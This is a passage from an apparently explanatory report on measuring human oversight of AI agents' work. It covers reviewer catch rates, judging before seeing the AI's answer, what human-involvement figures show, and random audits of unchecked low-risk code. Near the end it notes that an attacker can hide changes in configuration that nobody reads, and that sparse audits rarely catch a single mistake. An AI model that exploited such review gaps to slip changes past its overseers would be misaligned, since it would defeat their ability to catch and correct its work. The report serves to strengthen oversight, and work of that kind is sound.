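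Checklists are easy to complete, but the six-minute reviewer's employer could probably tick every item. Tests give direct evidence, but they need people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the AI system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would miss the worst ones, in which the checklist gives a clear pass but the reviewer catches almost nothing. Auditors would do better to test a random sample of the organisations that pass.

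Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely proves automation bias caused a failure, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest they weren't paying attention.

Some errors also depend on a standard that people dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring system treats a result as unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves this list may have missed an unfair result, or may have decided that a difference of one candidate proves little. Nobody can measure how well overseers detect unfairness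 until the organisation decides what counts as unfair.

Testers also need to count false alarms. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may comply by encouraging overseers to reject too much, which can harm the people the decisions affect.

### Seven conditions for oversight

In July 2026, Ghanem proposed seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator. The article reports no new experiment, so the evidence in the last column of the table comes from other sources.

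| Condition | Proposed indicator | How well supported is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors that the reviewer catches without help | Airport data support planted errors as a measure of detection ability; their use in code review is a proposal |
| Time | Usual review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | Proposed; a short time can rule out a check, but a long one can't confirm it |
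| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Proposed; the reviewer may not have read a complete record |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions where the reviewer recorded a view first, and how often it differed from the AI's | An experiment supports the general approach, but not this indicator |
| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time; corrections compared with the AI's error rate | Experiments confirm that people miss rare errors; the airport data support the catch rate |
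| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest | Proposed; people in separate teams can still make the same mistakes |
| Power to halt | Time taken to stop the system in drills | A drill measures this directly, but not whether anyone would notice a reason to stop |

Only the catch rates, and less directly the rate of corrections, show whether reviewers find errors. The other indicators show whether they had a reasonable chance to. An organisation that finds a low catch rate can use them to work out what to fix, but good scores on all of them wouldn't make up for failing to measure d. Lack of measurement is a common weakness in the field. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

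The table also omits motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sarah Sterz and others in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job properly. A tired or indifferent reviewer could satisfy most of Ghanem's indicators. A manager might notice the problem from a low catch rate, but would also have to ask why it was low.

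Finding an error prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For harm that an overseer can prevent completely by stepping in, a rough calculation is

share of harm prevented = share of errors caught × share the reviewer can block × share blocked in time

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors, has the authority to block 80% of those, and acts in time on 90% of the errors they can block prevents about 43% of the harm. The company could improve that figure by giving the reviewer more authority, even if the reviewer still caught only 60% of errors.

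### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may find it hard to think of another. Some researchers therefore ask people to write down their own judgement before the system shows its answer. For the migration, the reviewer could count the phone numbers in the old table and note where each should end up, then open the agent's script and compare. They wouldn't have to write their own script, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

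The main evidence comes from an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. The first asked people to decide before seeing the advice and then let them change their decision, the second showed the advice only on request, and the third made people wait for it. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation. Ghanem cites this experiment to support recording a judgement first, but only the first design required people to do that.

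Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. A company might therefore find that its reviewers dislike the procedure and that the reviewers who most need it benefit least. Ghanem predicts that reviewers who see an AI system's verdict first are more likely to share its blind spots, but lists this as an untested hypothesis.

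In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) designed a procedure in which an accountant records an estimate, sees the AI's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and then writes a conclusion explaining which advice they accepted. The researchers tested parts of the procedure, such as whether the system kept records in the right order, but not whether accountants made better judgements.

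They also warn that the extra step takes time, can become a formality, and can make people cling to a mistake. An accountant who first estimates a company's bad loans at £2 million may be reluctant to accept an AI estimate of £5 million, even if the higher figure is correct.

The procedure also produces better evidence. Suppose a loan officer decides 200 applications and always records a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. The officer disagrees with the AI in 40 cases and switches to its answer in 38 of them. An audit finds that the AI was wrong in ten of the 40, and that the officer had switched in nine of those ten. An ordinary log would show only that the officer's final decision matched the AI's in 198 of 200 cases. The fuller record shows that the officer had the right answer nine times and gave it up. More confidence or authority might solve that problem, but more training in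 spotting errors wouldn't.

### What does an 88% figure show?

Companies sometimes publish figures on human involvement that sound like evidence of oversight. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure came up in a discussion of whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, so it probably measured how much AI can do alone. But a reader could easily mistake it for the share of code changes that people check.

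Steering can involve checking, as when an engineer tells an agent that its migration drops phone numbers. But an engineer who only tells the agent which table to migrate has also steered it, and may never look at the result. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the other 12%.

Suppose two companies each make 100 changes using AI agents. At the first, engineers give the agents instructions for 88 of the changes but test none of the results. At the second, engineers steer only 20 but test all 100 for the errors they fear most. The first company would report much more human involvement, although only the second has checked anything. The first company's figure would also fall as its agents got better at working alone, which might look like a loss of oversight even though its engineers had never checked the results.

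For the 88% figure to count as evidence of oversight, Google DeepMind would have to report how many of those interventions corrected an error, which parts of the code people tested and what they tested for, and how many known errors its reviewers catch.

### A model claim for the migration

Suppose the six-minute reviewer's company wants to make an honest claim about the 300 lines. After the first approval, it asks a colleague who never saw the original prompt to spend an afternoon examining the change, and gives that colleague the authority to block it. The company has also planted errors in copies of old changes to measure how often its reviewers catch them. It could then publish this table, which applies only to the version of the code that the colleague examined.

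| Part | Property checked | Method | Measured detection rate | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration, 80 lines | No phone numbers lost | Trial run on a copy of the database, with 48,211 numbers before and after | 26 of 40 planted errors (65%) | Whether each number stayed with the right customer; whether the team can reverse the change |
| Retry logic, 40 lines | The number of attempts has a limit | Reading the code, and running it against a server that always fails | 17 of 20 planted errors (85%) | What happens when many requests fail at once |
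| Configuration, 20 lines | None | None | None | 18 lines; the reviewer edited the other two, but nobody tested the new values |
| Tests, 160 lines | All of them pass | Automatic run | Not measured | Whether they would expose a fault, since the agent wrote them along with the code |

The figures are invented, but a company could produce real ones. It has to measure the detection rate using the same method as the check, on the same kind of error. A trial run can miss lost phone numbers, for example if the copy of the database lacks the unusual records that trigger the loss.

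A customer can use the table to estimate the risk that remains after approval. If one migration in ten loses phone numbers and reviewers wrongly object to 5% of good ones, the earlier formula gives a risk of about 3.9% after approval, down from 10%. Because 40 planted errors is a small sample, the true detection rate could be from about 48% to 79%, which puts the remaining risk between about 2.4% and 5.7%.

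Most customers won't want the table, so a short version could read, "A person tested the migration for lost phone numbers and checked that the retries stop. Nobody checked most of the settings or the quality of the automated tests." That sounds less reassuring than "a human reviews every AI-written change", but a customer who cares about the settings will know to ask about them.

### Should a company admit that it left parts unchecked?

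The best argument for leaving low-risk parts unchecked is that it frees people to check the rest properly. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day to check two migrations and 18 configuration changes. One migration in ten has an error that takes 40 hours to repair, and one configuration change in 50 has an error that takes an hour. A proper check catches 60% of errors and takes 25 minutes for a migration and three for a configuration change. A three-minute check of a migration catches only 10%.

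If the reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 20 changes, the checks save an average of about one hour of repairs a day. If the reviewer instead checks both migrations properly and uses the last ten minutes for three of the configuration changes, the checks save about 4.8 hours, even though 15 changes go unchecked.

People who have to check everything may also come to dislike the work. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave subject experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' experiences but not how many grading errors they caught, so they don't show that the other approaches work better.

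Ghanem would let AI act without approval if its actions are easy to undo, would do little harm if they went wrong, can be checked by an independent test, and give attackers little chance to interfere. When there are many limited, reversible actions to review, Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one. This hypothesis is also untested, but the results on approval fatigue make it plausible.

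Someone may call a part low-risk because they don't want to check it. In code, they might skip a single configuration line, even though that line may determine which database a migration changes. The AI Act has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers can decide for themselves that some systems in normally high-risk areas pose no significant risk, without a regulator reviewing the decision first. Someone other than the agent and the person who wants to skip the check should therefore decide which parts are low-risk.

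An attacker who knows that nobody reads the configuration can hide something there. The company can reduce this risk by auditing some low-risk changes at random without announcing which. If it audits one in 20 and the auditor catches 60% of errors, a mistake that an agent makes once has only a 3% chance of being caught. If the agent repeats the mistake in 50 changes, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 78%. Random audits are therefore much more likely to catch a repeated mistake than a single one, even if the single one is disastrous, so a company should leave a part unchecked only if it could tolerate the worst mistake that part might contain.
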